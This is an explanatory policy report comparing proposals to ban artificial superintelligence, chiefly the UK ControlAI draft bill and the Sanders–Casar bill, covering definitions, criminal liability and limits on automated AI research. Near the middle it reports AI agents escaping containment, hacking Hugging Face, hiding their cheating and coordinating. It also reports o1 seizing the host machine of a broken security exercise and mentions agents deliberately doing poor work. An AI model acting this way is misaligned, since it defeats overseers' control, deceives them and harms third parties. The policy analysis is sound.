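# National first-phase measures in plans to halt superintelligence

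## The plans and what each asks of a single country

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI substantially more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies are working towards it. Some researchers, campaign groups and legislators hold that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control, and that governments should therefore stop anyone from building one. Between 2024 and 2026 they published plans for doing so, ranging from essays to model treaties and two bills, one in London and one in Washington. The plans differ considerably in what they would forbid, but most would bring about a halt in stages, and most give a single country work to do before any international agreement is in force. This early work, the first phase, relies on ordinary tools of national government, such as criminal offences, licences, reporting duties for the owners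 of computing equipment, and powers of inspection.

*A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published in October 2024, shows the scheme most plainly. It has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately adopt institutions, laws and policies to prevent anyone from developing ASI for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions, because national measures could collapse under rivalry between states, or some state or private group might go ahead regardless. In Phase 2, Flourishing, once the danger is contained, scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and how to engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people could benefit from very powerful AI and stay in charge of it.

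Twenty years is an ambitious figure for a phase made of national laws. It depends on correct execution, and the plan refers to countries in the plural. A prohibition in one country does not stop a laboratory in another, so Phase 0 could deliver its 20 years only if every country able to host a serious attempt adopted it at about the same time, which is close to having a treaty already. A country acting alone gains only control over what happens on its own territory and a better position to press others to do the same.

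The plans begin with national law mostly because it is faster. A legislature already has authority over the companies and data centres within its borders and need not wait for a rival government to agree. ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads, presents its British bill in these terms. *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the page announcing the draft, describes a domestic prohibition as a first step toward an international agreement.

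### Terms the plans share

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as forecasting the weather or predicting the shape of a protein. Tool AI is a looser term for systems that may be quite capable but that people direct and can switch off. The plans target general systems at or beyond the current frontier and are meant to leave most narrow and tool AI unrestricted.

Such a system is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, using vast amounts of text and other data, until the system performs well. Running the system, also called inference, means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. The distinction matters for lawmakers because a limit on training takes effect before a dangerous system exists, while a limit on running can also cover systems that companies have already built.

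Both activities consist of arithmetic, which is measured in two units. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) instead measures the speed of equipment, meaning how many operations a chip or a data centre can perform each second. For example, one H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, has a speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so a data centre with 10,000 of them has a speed of about 10^19 FLOP/s. At full speed, it would perform 10^25 FLOP in a million seconds, or eleven and a half days. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of their chips' theoretical speed, so the same job would take about a month.

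AI chips are processors built to do this sort of arithmetic in bulk. Very few companies can design or manufacture the best ones, and a large training run needs thousands of them in one place and a lot of electricity. This makes chips far easier to count than ideas or computer code, which is why so many of the plans rely on them. Because chips vary in speed, drafters often count in H100-equivalents, each being the quantity of chips that would match the speed of one H100.

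The plans also refer repeatedly to precursors, which are capabilities, resources or research aims that a plan restricts because they bring ASI closer. The precursor that worries the drafters most is automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train other AI systems with little human direction.

### Nine documents

The nine documents, none of which is law, are either domestic-first or treaty-first plans. The prohibitions in a domestic-first plan would bind one country immediately, whatever other countries do, while those in a treaty-first plan would bind only once an international agreement takes effect. Domestic-first plans also eventually aim for a treaty, so the two groups differ in what a government must do at the start.

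*A Narrow Path* starts with domestic measures. It is a policy plan addressed to governments in general, and a legislature would have to turn its proposals into law. In March 2025, ControlAI made its case to the US government in a written submission while the White House was collecting public comment for its AI Action Plan. Such submissions do not bind the government.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a complete draft statute for the United Kingdom, in 42 sections, written with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. It would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate an ASI system, defined by its ability to overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It would also restrict three classes of precursor, give inspectors and ministers powers to enforce the rules, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide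 prohibition. The responsible minister would be the Home Secretary, who oversees policing and domestic security, which fits the bill's treatment of ASI as a security threat more than a matter of industrial policy. The Act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, regardless of what other countries do.

Under ControlAI's draft, nobody commits an offence solely through activities wholly outside the United Kingdom. Work counts as British when a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. The draft could well cover Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but it would not cover a company that did all its work in California.

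The American counterpart comes from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator for Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page public summary, describes a permanent ban on ASI and a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has rules in place. The pause is the main difference from the British draft, which would let developers of advanced AI carry on from the first day if they avoided ASI and its precursors, though that might not be easy. After the pause, the new agency would require developers to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,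 Sanders* (2026). Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke warmly of the medical breakthroughs that AI might bring.

Anthony Aguirre's March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* is also on the domestic-first side, though less firmly than the bills. Aguirre is a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He proposes that governments cap the computing power used for AI and make developers liable for harm caused by their most dangerous systems, and he wants to encourage companies to build tool AI instead. National law can do much of this, but the caps would be fully effective only once the main AI powers share them.

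The remaining four plans depend on an agreement. In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a model treaty to prevent the premature creation of ASI. It consists of articles with commentary and envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. No government has signed it or, as far as is publicly known, proposed it. A related draft treaty appears in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft is meant to show readers what the book's remedy would look like as a treaty.

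Treaty-first plans still give a single country work to do. MIRI proposes that governments build an "Off Switch", its name for the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI development, before anyone orders a halt. A country with an Off Switch would know where its chips are and have the legal authority to shut them down, but would not yet have prohibited anything. Every treaty of this kind also needs national law afterwards to bind the companies that train AI, since the parties to the treaty are states.

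PauseAI, a protest and lobbying organisation that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, publishes its proposal on its website and occasionally revises it. The proposal mainly seeks a treaty that would pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems, with an international agency to oversee it. PauseAI has also urged individual countries to pause on their own.

The most recent of the non-legislative texts is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI development might run out of control. The title "Plan A" suggests a treaty-first approach. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had used the term in an October 2025 essay for the case in which governments have enough political will for a strong international agreement that lets everyone slow down. He labeled the less hopeful cases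 B, C and D.

Seven of the nine documents compare as follows across the working parts of a halt. The column on enforcement gives the main instrument only.

| Plan | Ban | Precursors | Compute thresholds | Licences | Chips | Enforcement | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Yes | Restricted | Yes | Yes | Tracked | Regulator | Domestic |
| UK draft bill | Yes | Restricted | None | None | Reported | Prison | Domestic |
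| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes | Banned | Unstated | Charter | Exports | Prison | Domestic |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes | Tracked | Liability | Domestic |
| MIRI agreement | Yes | Restricted | Yes | Partial | Monitored | Inspection | Treaty |
| Yudkowsky–Soares treaty draft | Yes | Restricted | Yes | Partial | Monitored | Inspection | Treaty |
| PauseAI proposal | Pause | Partial | Yes | Yes | Tracked | Agency | Treaty |

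ControlAI's UK draft bill would require large suppliers of compute to record who uses it, how much and, where they know, for what purpose. It does not set a compute threshold or require developers to get permission. Every other plan with a published position on the matter sets a threshold, and most require developers to get permission before crossing it, including *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI is also behind. Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill gives no compute figure, and the chip measures it mentions are export controls.

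### The two bills since September 2026

ControlAI published the British text on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons the next day. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law. The bill is a private member's bill, which means the government does not sponsor it. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, because parliamentary time is short and the government usually does not support them. Members often propose them to draw attention to an issue. Sobel argued on the website PoliticsHome that the effort would make the government confront the threat, and he wanted AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

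On the day of Sobel's speech, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not back the ban but were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat, Scottish National and other parties wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They asked him to support the bill and to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026) in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. The government still held that the bill was not the right approach.

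The letter shows cross-party support, including from people who have run departments. It does not show support from anywhere near a majority of Parliament, since the Commons alone has 650 members and the Lords several hundred more. More parliamentarians back regulation in general than back this bill. Sobel says he is one of over 125 who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, which a minister could meet without prohibiting anything outright.

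The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on Friday 13 November. The Commons sat that day, but Sobel's bill is not among the 22 private members' bills listed for second reading in UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026). The list includes no explanation or new date. Sponsors often move private members' bills to a later Friday when there is no prospect of a debate, so Sobel has not necessarily given up. Still, the bill had not passed its second reading by the scheduled date.

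Discussion in Parliament has moved to AI regulation more broadly. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) previewed a debate on 19 November, the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for restrictions on what he calls runaway machine intelligence. A backbench debate cannot advance a bill or bind ministers. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that was keen to lead on AI regulation but struggling to agree how far its rules should go.

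The American bill began with poorer prospects and, if anything, more public attention. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. President Trump opposed the substance of the bill without naming it. At the United Nations that week, he repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. More surprisingly, several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself.

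Some who share the sponsors' worry withheld support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a more measured approach was necessary. Earlier in the month, he had argued for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Casar acknowledged that others, including people in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Some supporters of this treaty-first position want a halt, and others do not.

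The proposal had no bill number when its sponsors unveiled it, and no committee hearing or vote appears to have followed. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

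## What the ban on superintelligence forbids

A criminal ban on superintelligence has to define something nobody has yet built, clearly enough for a court to decide whether a particular system or research project is covered. Some drafters define it by comparing a system's abilities with those of people, and others by what the system could do to people or a government if it acted against them. An AI might outperform most professionals years before it could threaten a government, so how early a ban starts to apply depends largely on which definition is used.

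### The definitions

Section 3 of ControlAI's British draft defines an ASI system as one able to do serious damage to national security through its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition does not mention how intelligent the system is. A prosecutor would have to prove both that the system can do damage on that scale and that the damage would come from its power over those authorities. An AI that helps a terrorist design a pathogen is dangerous, but it is arguably not ASI under section 3, because the harm would come from the pathogen.

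The five verbs set very different standards. Neutralising the armed forces would be very hard, but ordinary criminals circumvent the police every day. The requirement of serious damage to national security excludes trivial cases, but a system that could break into government networks and cover its tracks might satisfy the section without being more intelligent than people in general. It is also unclear whether the system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. A court would probably require only one, because a ban that applied only once a machine could defeat the army, the ministers, the spies and the police together would come too late to be of much use.

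Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argues for treating ASI as a security threat in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. He argues that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, while a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, which would make it a threat actor in its own right. Section 3 takes much the same view, treating ASI as something like a hostile power.

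Sanders and Casar's one-page summary gives two alternative tests for ASI. A system is ASI if its cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It is also ASI if it could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The definition's wording seems to have changed before the full text came out. On 3 September the announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the bill as forthcoming. Three weeks later ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story by a reporter who had the bill before other outlets, described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability".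 Roll Call also uses "exceeds", and Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. All three mention the destruction of humanity, which is absent from the summary, and none mentions a system that only matches people. Because they paraphrase the definition, its exact words remain uncertain, including whether it keeps the phrase about easy modification.

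If the definition includes the word "match", a machine as good as a person counts as superintelligence, although most researchers would call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reserve "superintelligence" for something well beyond that. A machine that only equals people is lawful under the version that leaves the word out. Neither version, as published or reported, specifies which humans the court should compare the machine with. A model could beat the average adult at nearly every desk task and still lose to the best specialist in most fields.

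The phrase about modification, if it is kept, would stop a developer from avoiding the ban by releasing a system with its strongest abilities switched off. The 1994 US federal ban on large-capacity ammunition magazines took the same approach, covering any magazine that an owner could readily convert to hold more than ten rounds. Anyone can count the rounds a converted magazine holds, but it is often hard to know, without trying, how much a finished AI model would gain from a little more training or better software tools.

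MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the highest bar for what counts as superintelligence. It defines ASI as any AI with cognitive performance so far above human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same definition. An AI that could overthrow one government but not destroy humanity would not meet it. Yet the agreement is meant to halt progress much earlier, before anyone creates even an AGI able to automate AI research. The definition makes sense only because other articles of the agreement impose that earlier halt.

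They defined AI itself more loosely, and conceded that their definition may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a ban confined to machine learning might encourage researchers to look for another route to superintelligence. The British draft is also broad in practice. It covers any system that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance, which describes almost everything built with machine learning.

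*A Narrow Path* describes the danger as AI that is vastly more powerful than people and that nobody knows how to control, but it gives no statutory definition of superintelligence. ControlAI's follow-up campaign, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, asks countries to ban the "deliberate development" of superintelligence. Read strictly, that would excuse a company that produced it by accident, but ControlAI's British draft covers that case too.

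### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Section 7 of the British draft makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop an ASI system or to facilitate its development, whether or not such a system ever exists. The prosecution must show the work's purpose. Company documents would help, since many AI companies openly state that they aim to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, but they might not be enough. A director could tell the jury that the company wanted a machine that was smarter than people and obeyed them, and never wanted one that could defeat the police. The prosecution would reply that anything that capable could also defeat the police, and that English law allows a jury to find intention where the accused foresaw a result as virtually certain. Expert witnesses would disagree about this.

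Under the draft, facilitating the development of ASI also includes automated AI research and work designed to materially improve "precursor skills" such as hacking. This makes the prosecution's case easier, because it would be enough to prove that a company was deliberately improving its model's ability to hack, even if nobody there had ever thought about superintelligence.

Under Section 7, people accused of intentionally developing superintelligence cannot defend themselves on the grounds that they meant to produce benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or did the work as an adjunct to other research. This rules out most of what a leading AI company would want to say in its defence, namely that it is building the technology for everyone's good and under a careful safety policy.

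Under the draft, a developer who never intended to create ASI can still be guilty through reckless disregard. The prosecution would have to show a substantial risk that the work could develop ASI or facilitate its development. It would also have to show that the accused failed to give the risk due consideration, or went ahead regardless, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. A laboratory that never considered the risk could therefore be convicted if it should have. This is harsher than the usual rule in English criminal law, which since a House of Lords decision in 2003 has generally treated people as reckless only if they were aware of the risk they were taking.

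Section 8 requires the court to presume a substantial risk if the work materially improved a precursor skill or had a material connection with one. The draft does not specify whether the accused may rebut this presumption. Under a neighbouring provision, a breach of the government's prescribed precautions is enough to establish recklessness "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". The presumption of risk lacks those words, and a prosecutor could argue that Parliament left them out on purpose. If that argument succeeded, almost the only question left at trial would be whether the developer had behaved reasonably.

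The court must consider how foreseeable the risk was, whether the accused ignored warnings or test results, and whether they took precautions beyond those required. Precautions count only if their purpose was to prevent superintelligence from coming into existence. A company would therefore get no credit for building a highly secure facility to contain a superintelligence, which makes sense if the drafters are right that nobody can control one.

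Individuals, who face a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, have a defence that companies lack. To use it, an engineer who took part in an unlawful project must show that they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who had private doubts and carried on would probably fail the second condition.

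Deploying or operating an ASI system is a separate offence under section 9. The definition matters most here because the prosecution must prove that the system is ASI. It must also prove intention, and section 9 has no recklessness offence like the one for development. It is unclear whether the accused must have known that the system was ASI or need only have meant to switch it on. The developer would usually be guilty under section 7 already, but the ambiguity could matter for a customer who bought the system or a thief who stole its weights, since they might not be. Under section 10, anyone who continues the activity commits a new offence each day.

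Section 11 binds the Crown, so the prohibition extends to government departments, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. British statutes ordinarily bind the Crown only if they provide for it, so without this section the ban might not have covered the Ministry of Defence. Many Acts that bind the Crown exempt it from prosecution but let a court declare its conduct unlawful. The draft has no such clause, and it is unclear how anyone would prosecute a ministry under it.

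The draft exempts wholly foreign work, but under section 38 a person abroad can engage in activities in the United Kingdom by directing, controlling or materially influencing work there. The court may consider funding decisions, the power to approve or end a project, the allocation of staff and computing equipment, and the setting of technical objectives. An executive in California who approved the budget for a London team could therefore be guilty without leaving California. A London team that designed a training run for servers in Finland might also be guilty, depending on whether its share of the work was "substantial", which the draft does not define.

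An American prosecutor would face different problems. The Sanders–Casar summary does not specify what a defendant must have known or intended. When the definition of a serious federal offence leaves this out, courts usually require some form of knowledge. In 1994, for instance, the Supreme Court held that a man could not be guilty of possessing an unregistered machine gun unless he knew his rifle had the features that made it a machine gun. By analogy, the government might have to prove that a developer knew how its system compared with people. That could be fairly simple, since developers test their models constantly and keep the results. It would be much harder to prove that a system had the power to disempower humanity. "Undermining" the government is also vague enough to invite a constitutional challenge, because American courts strike down criminal laws that do not give people fair notice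 of what they forbid.

MIRI's two treaties create no crimes, but they require the parties to assume that any unauthorised AI development exceeding the treaty's training limits is aimed at ASI. This spares governments a hopeless argument about motives. If a national legislature copied the rule into criminal law, a fixed assumption about the accused's intent would be hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. The legislature would do better to make the excessive training itself the crime.

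### A model that does most office work

In a hypothetical case, a current frontier model does most of the office work of lawyers, accountants and programmers as well as an expert would. Its developer has tested it thoroughly and found no ability to resist the police or any other arm of the state.

| Text | Is the model ASI? | What else could apply |
|---|---|---|
| UK draft bill | No | Rules on precursors |
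| Sanders–Casar, September summary | Very probably | Pause on advanced AI |
| Sanders–Casar, text as reported | Doubtful | Pause on advanced AI |
| MIRI agreement and book treaty | No | Limits on further training |

Under the British draft, anyone may run the model, because it does not threaten the authorities in section 3. A company could lawfully sell it but still have committed a crime by creating it. A model this capable has probably become better at hacking or persuasion during development, and if the improvement was material, the presumption of substantial risk would apply.

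The American result depends on whether superintelligence must exceed people or only match them, which is disputed. If matching is enough, the model is very probably superintelligence, and the new federal agency would supervise its destruction. If the model must exceed people, the developer could reasonably argue that it only equals an expert. The government might answer that the model does in four minutes what takes the expert a day, but it is unclear from the published descriptions whether speed counts as cognitive performance. Stan's version also requires the system to outperform people in most domains or tasks, and office work, though a large part of the economy, may not be most of what human minds do. Even if the developer won that argument, the temporary pause on advanced AI could stop further work on the model.

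Neither of MIRI's texts would class the model as ASI, and MIRI wants to preserve access to existing AI, so the owner could probably keep it running under supervision. But training a successor on the same scale would breach the treaty's limits, and the assumption about aims would then apply. On its definition alone, *A Narrow Path* would not class the model as superintelligence either, because a model that equals an expert is not "vastly more powerful than us".

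The hard case is slightly artificial because it assumes that the tests settle the matter, when a model can have an ability that its testers did not find. Recent evidence is also less clear-cut than the example. In the Hugging Face incident, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They also tried to hide their cheating and coordination. Breaking into one company is much less than overpowering a state, but a British prosecutor would certainly want the jury to hear about it and would rely heavily on the word "circumvent".

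### Can a court judge superintelligence in advance?

Some proposals define the forbidden system as whatever could lead to human extinction. Hernández (2025), who wants a ban to work, raises the main legal objection to these definitions in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. If the outcome defines the offence, Hernández argues, the law cannot apply until the outcome has happened, and by then there may be no courts to enforce it.

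Taken literally, this objection does not fit the texts above, which all refer to what a system could do, whether or not it ever does it. Section 7 of the British draft also punishes attempts to create such a system. A narrower form of the objection still holds, because nobody can safely test whether an AI is able to destroy humanity, and before the AI exists there is nothing to test. A court would have to rely on predictions about what a training run is likely to produce, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows what scale of training would lead to particularly dangerous capabilities.

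*What could a policy banning AGI look like* (TsviBT, 2024) questions how much of a problem it is to define AGI, and Hernández addresses the point that legal systems use fuzzy definitions all the time. Hernández argues that society can absorb a mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not one about superintelligence. Companies would also exploit the uncertainty. Multinationals routinely arrange their taxes to stay just inside the law while defeating its purpose, and an AI ban that companies could mostly avoid in the same way would fail.

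Hernández would therefore prohibit measurable precursors and attach strict liability to them, so prosecutors would not have to prove intention or carelessness. The model is nuclear agreements, under which inspectors work with fixed quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Missile controls similarly begin at a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres. For AI, the equivalent might be the ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically, though Hernández offers these only as illustrations. Left to themselves, policymakers would probably limit computing power because it is the easiest to measure, and companies would then find ways around the limits.

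The argument for measurable limits is strong, but the nuclear comparison makes it look stronger than it is. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb requires, but nobody has a comparable figure for superintelligence, and MIRI's drafters describe their own numbers as guesses. A capability test is not obviously firmer, since experts can disagree about whether a model has deceived someone systematically or merely made repeated mistakes. With any fixed limit, companies also know exactly how far they may go.

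A ban could combine a list of precise limits with a broad definition of ASI, and British tax law is a possible model. It has thousands of precise rules, and in 2013 Parliament added a general rule against abusive arrangements that comply with the details but defeat the purpose. The broad definition of ASI would seldom decide a case, but a company that had engineered its way around every numerical limit would still risk violating the ban.

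MIRI's draft agreement goes beyond the definition for a related reason, which is that someone could build superintelligence by accident. MIRI compares the agreement with the international protocol against blinding laser weapons, which prohibits using lasers specifically designed to blind people but does not stop anyone from making such a laser by accident. An accidental superintelligence would be just as deadly as a deliberate one, so the agreement's first article also prohibits activities that "materially advance toward ASI".

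### How much each plan depends on its definition

The MIRI agreement depends least on its definition of superintelligence. Its limits on training, controls on chips and restrictions on research would still apply without the definition, because each has its own terms. The same is true of the treaty in the book's supplement. *A Narrow Path* likewise has separate limits on precursors and computing power. Aguirre's essay and PauseAI's proposal rely mainly on controlling large training runs, so they too could work without an exact definition.

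The British draft is somewhere in the middle. Without section 3, deploying or operating ASI would not be an offence, and it would be unclear what treaty ministers were supposed to seek. The ban on automated AI research would survive because it is a separate offence. So would the offence of ignoring the prescribed precautions, which requires no proof of intention and comes closest to the strict liability that Hernández recommends. Most prosecutors would presumably start with these two offences and bring the main charge only when the evidence was very strong.

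Sanders and Casar's bill depends the most on its definition of superintelligence, though this would become apparent only after its pause ends. During the pause, the bill would halt advanced systems whether or not they are superintelligent. Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary sets the threshold for advanced systems at 10^25 training operations. After the pause, the new agency would have to decide, for each company's application to develop an advanced system, whether the system was superintelligent and therefore permanently illegal. A separate ban on systems with certain warning signs, such as the capacity to deceive humans, would settle some applications. For the rest, officials would need to know whether "exceeds human cognitive ability" means better than most people or better than the best of them.

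## Limits on precursor capabilities and automated AI research

Officials might recognise a superintelligent system only once it was running and they could no longer stop it. Most of the plans therefore restrict precursors as well, by forbidding either certain kinds of research or systems with certain abilities.

Automated AI research worries the drafters most because people could lose control of it. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, argues that AI companies intend to hand much of their research to AI systems as soon as the systems can do it, and that afterwards no company or country will control what happens. Scher and colleagues think automating research could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They add that stopping early is less intrusive, because once a dangerous model exists,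 a government must monitor what people do with it as well as what they train.

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the more capable system that resulted, much as people do, and that regulators should put more effort into other risks. This argument concerns what an AI would choose, so it is less reassuring when a laboratory orders its agents to build the next model, unless the agents refuse or deliberately do the job badly.

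### *A Narrow Path* and "found systems"

Besides ASI, *A Narrow Path* would forbid unbounded AIs, AIs that break out of their environment, and AIs that improve other AIs. Miotti explained all three prohibitions in an interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast (*Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*).

An AI is unbounded if its developer cannot predict, before deployment, what it will and will not be able to do. Engineers calculate how much traffic a bridge will bear before they build it, and Miotti wants AI developers to meet a similar standard. A network that only detects cancer in medical images would pass easily, as would AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A general system could also pass if its developer showed that it lacked the abilities that worry the government, such as helping to make biological weapons. Miotti suggests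 that it might be enough to show that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not derived any from other material.

ControlAI's US submission turns this into a conditional ban, which a developer can lift with a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe). Miotti points out that developers may still be discovering what a model can do a year after its release. If so, few of today's general models would qualify.

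The rule on breakout is closer to a flat ban. Miotti's example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 on a computer security exercise. The exercise was broken, so o1 gained control of the machine hosting the exercise, started a new environment and solved the problem there. It never left the server, and Miotti accepts that people disagree about whether this was a real breakout. A developer who finds such an ability would have to remove or contain it, and if neither is possible, Miotti thinks the system should not exist. Under the ControlAI submission, the regulator could also forbid an AI from accessing outside systems, even with their owners' permission, if it judged the access unsafe by design. That could affect ordinary products, such as an assistant that reads a customer's email and makes purchases.

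The plan's ban on AIs improving AIs applies when one "found system" improves another. The plan uses this term for AI that people obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing it themselves. A programmer can explain each line of a spreadsheet program, but a language model's weights come from training, and its developer does not fully understand them.

In Miotti's view, the clearest violation would be GPT-4 helping considerably with the development of GPT-5. People could still improve AI systems themselves, use handwritten software to optimise other handwritten software, and use AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development or to design chips. When the interviewer asked about an OpenAI researcher who uses code from a language model to improve the company's systems, Miotti called this an edge case and said the courts would have to settle such questions. In the US version, a regulator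 would enforce the prohibitions, even against models too small to need a training licence.

### Too costly or too weak

Soon after ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a critic who liked much of the plan argued online that it should drop the ban on AIs improving AIs. The critic thought the ban added little protection beyond the other rules and would be too unpopular to pass or, if softened enough to pass, too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the definition of found systems already limited the burden, because the ban would affect only a very small subset of AI activities and leave most harmless software alone. Another reader answered that nearly all useful AI systems today, including ChatGPT, are found systems, so the rule was still fairly onerous.

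The reply is correct about software in general, since most programs are handwritten. But the rejoinder is more relevant to the companies the law is meant to restrain, because they build found systems and their engineers use found systems to do it. Miotti said in the same interview that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their current models to speed up work on the next ones. A strict ban would stop this, while one that exempted engineers' coding assistants would need some way to distinguish them from automated researchers.

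Under ControlAI's British draft, the test is whether a person approved the work beforehand. Section 6 defines a class of precursor called an accelerant, a scientific or technological objective that would make ASI significantly more likely or feasible. The Home Secretary must specify automated AI research as an accelerant and may add others with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. Section 14 makes it a crime to intentionally engage in activities that fall within the description. This is a flat ban, with the same penalties as for developing ASI. Staff may still use AI in their research if it does not act with "material autonomy".

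### A laboratory that approves only the result

Suppose a London laboratory runs several hundred AI agents. The agents propose changes to a training method, test them in small experiments and build on the ones that work. After a month they produce a finished method, which the staff review before deciding whether to use it for the next model.

The agents' work matches several items in section 6's list of AI research and development, including generating and selecting hypotheses, training and testing systems, and running a research project from end to end. The agents have material autonomy if they meet two conditions. The first is that they determine or materially influence the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, which they plainly do because they chose the experiments. The second is that no person specified or approved those things "in advance of each material stage". The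 staff approved the result only after the agents had finished, so the agents meet this condition too, and the laboratory has very probably committed a crime.

Its lawyers could argue that the staff set the objective at the start by asking for a better training method, and that this is enough because the section says "objectives, agenda, designs or methods". A court would probably reject this argument, because the agents chose the designs and methods and nobody approved those in advance. If the court accepted it, a one-line instruction would make almost any amount of automated research lawful.

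The better argument is about purpose. The draft defines automated AI research as the objective of enabling AI systems to do research. A laboratory that built its own research agents has clearly pursued that objective, but a company that rented another firm's agents could claim that it only wanted a better chatbot. The definition is awkward because it describes an objective, while section 14 punishes activities.

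The laboratory could also have a member of staff approve each round of experiments before it began, and the same agents could then run the same experiments lawfully. How much this would achieve depends on whether the person understands the proposals. The draft's definition of precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but Section 6 has no such wording, so one employee who approves 400 proposals in a morning might be enough. Approval would slow research a great deal if done carefully and hardly at all if done carelessly, which is a milder form of the critic's dilemma.

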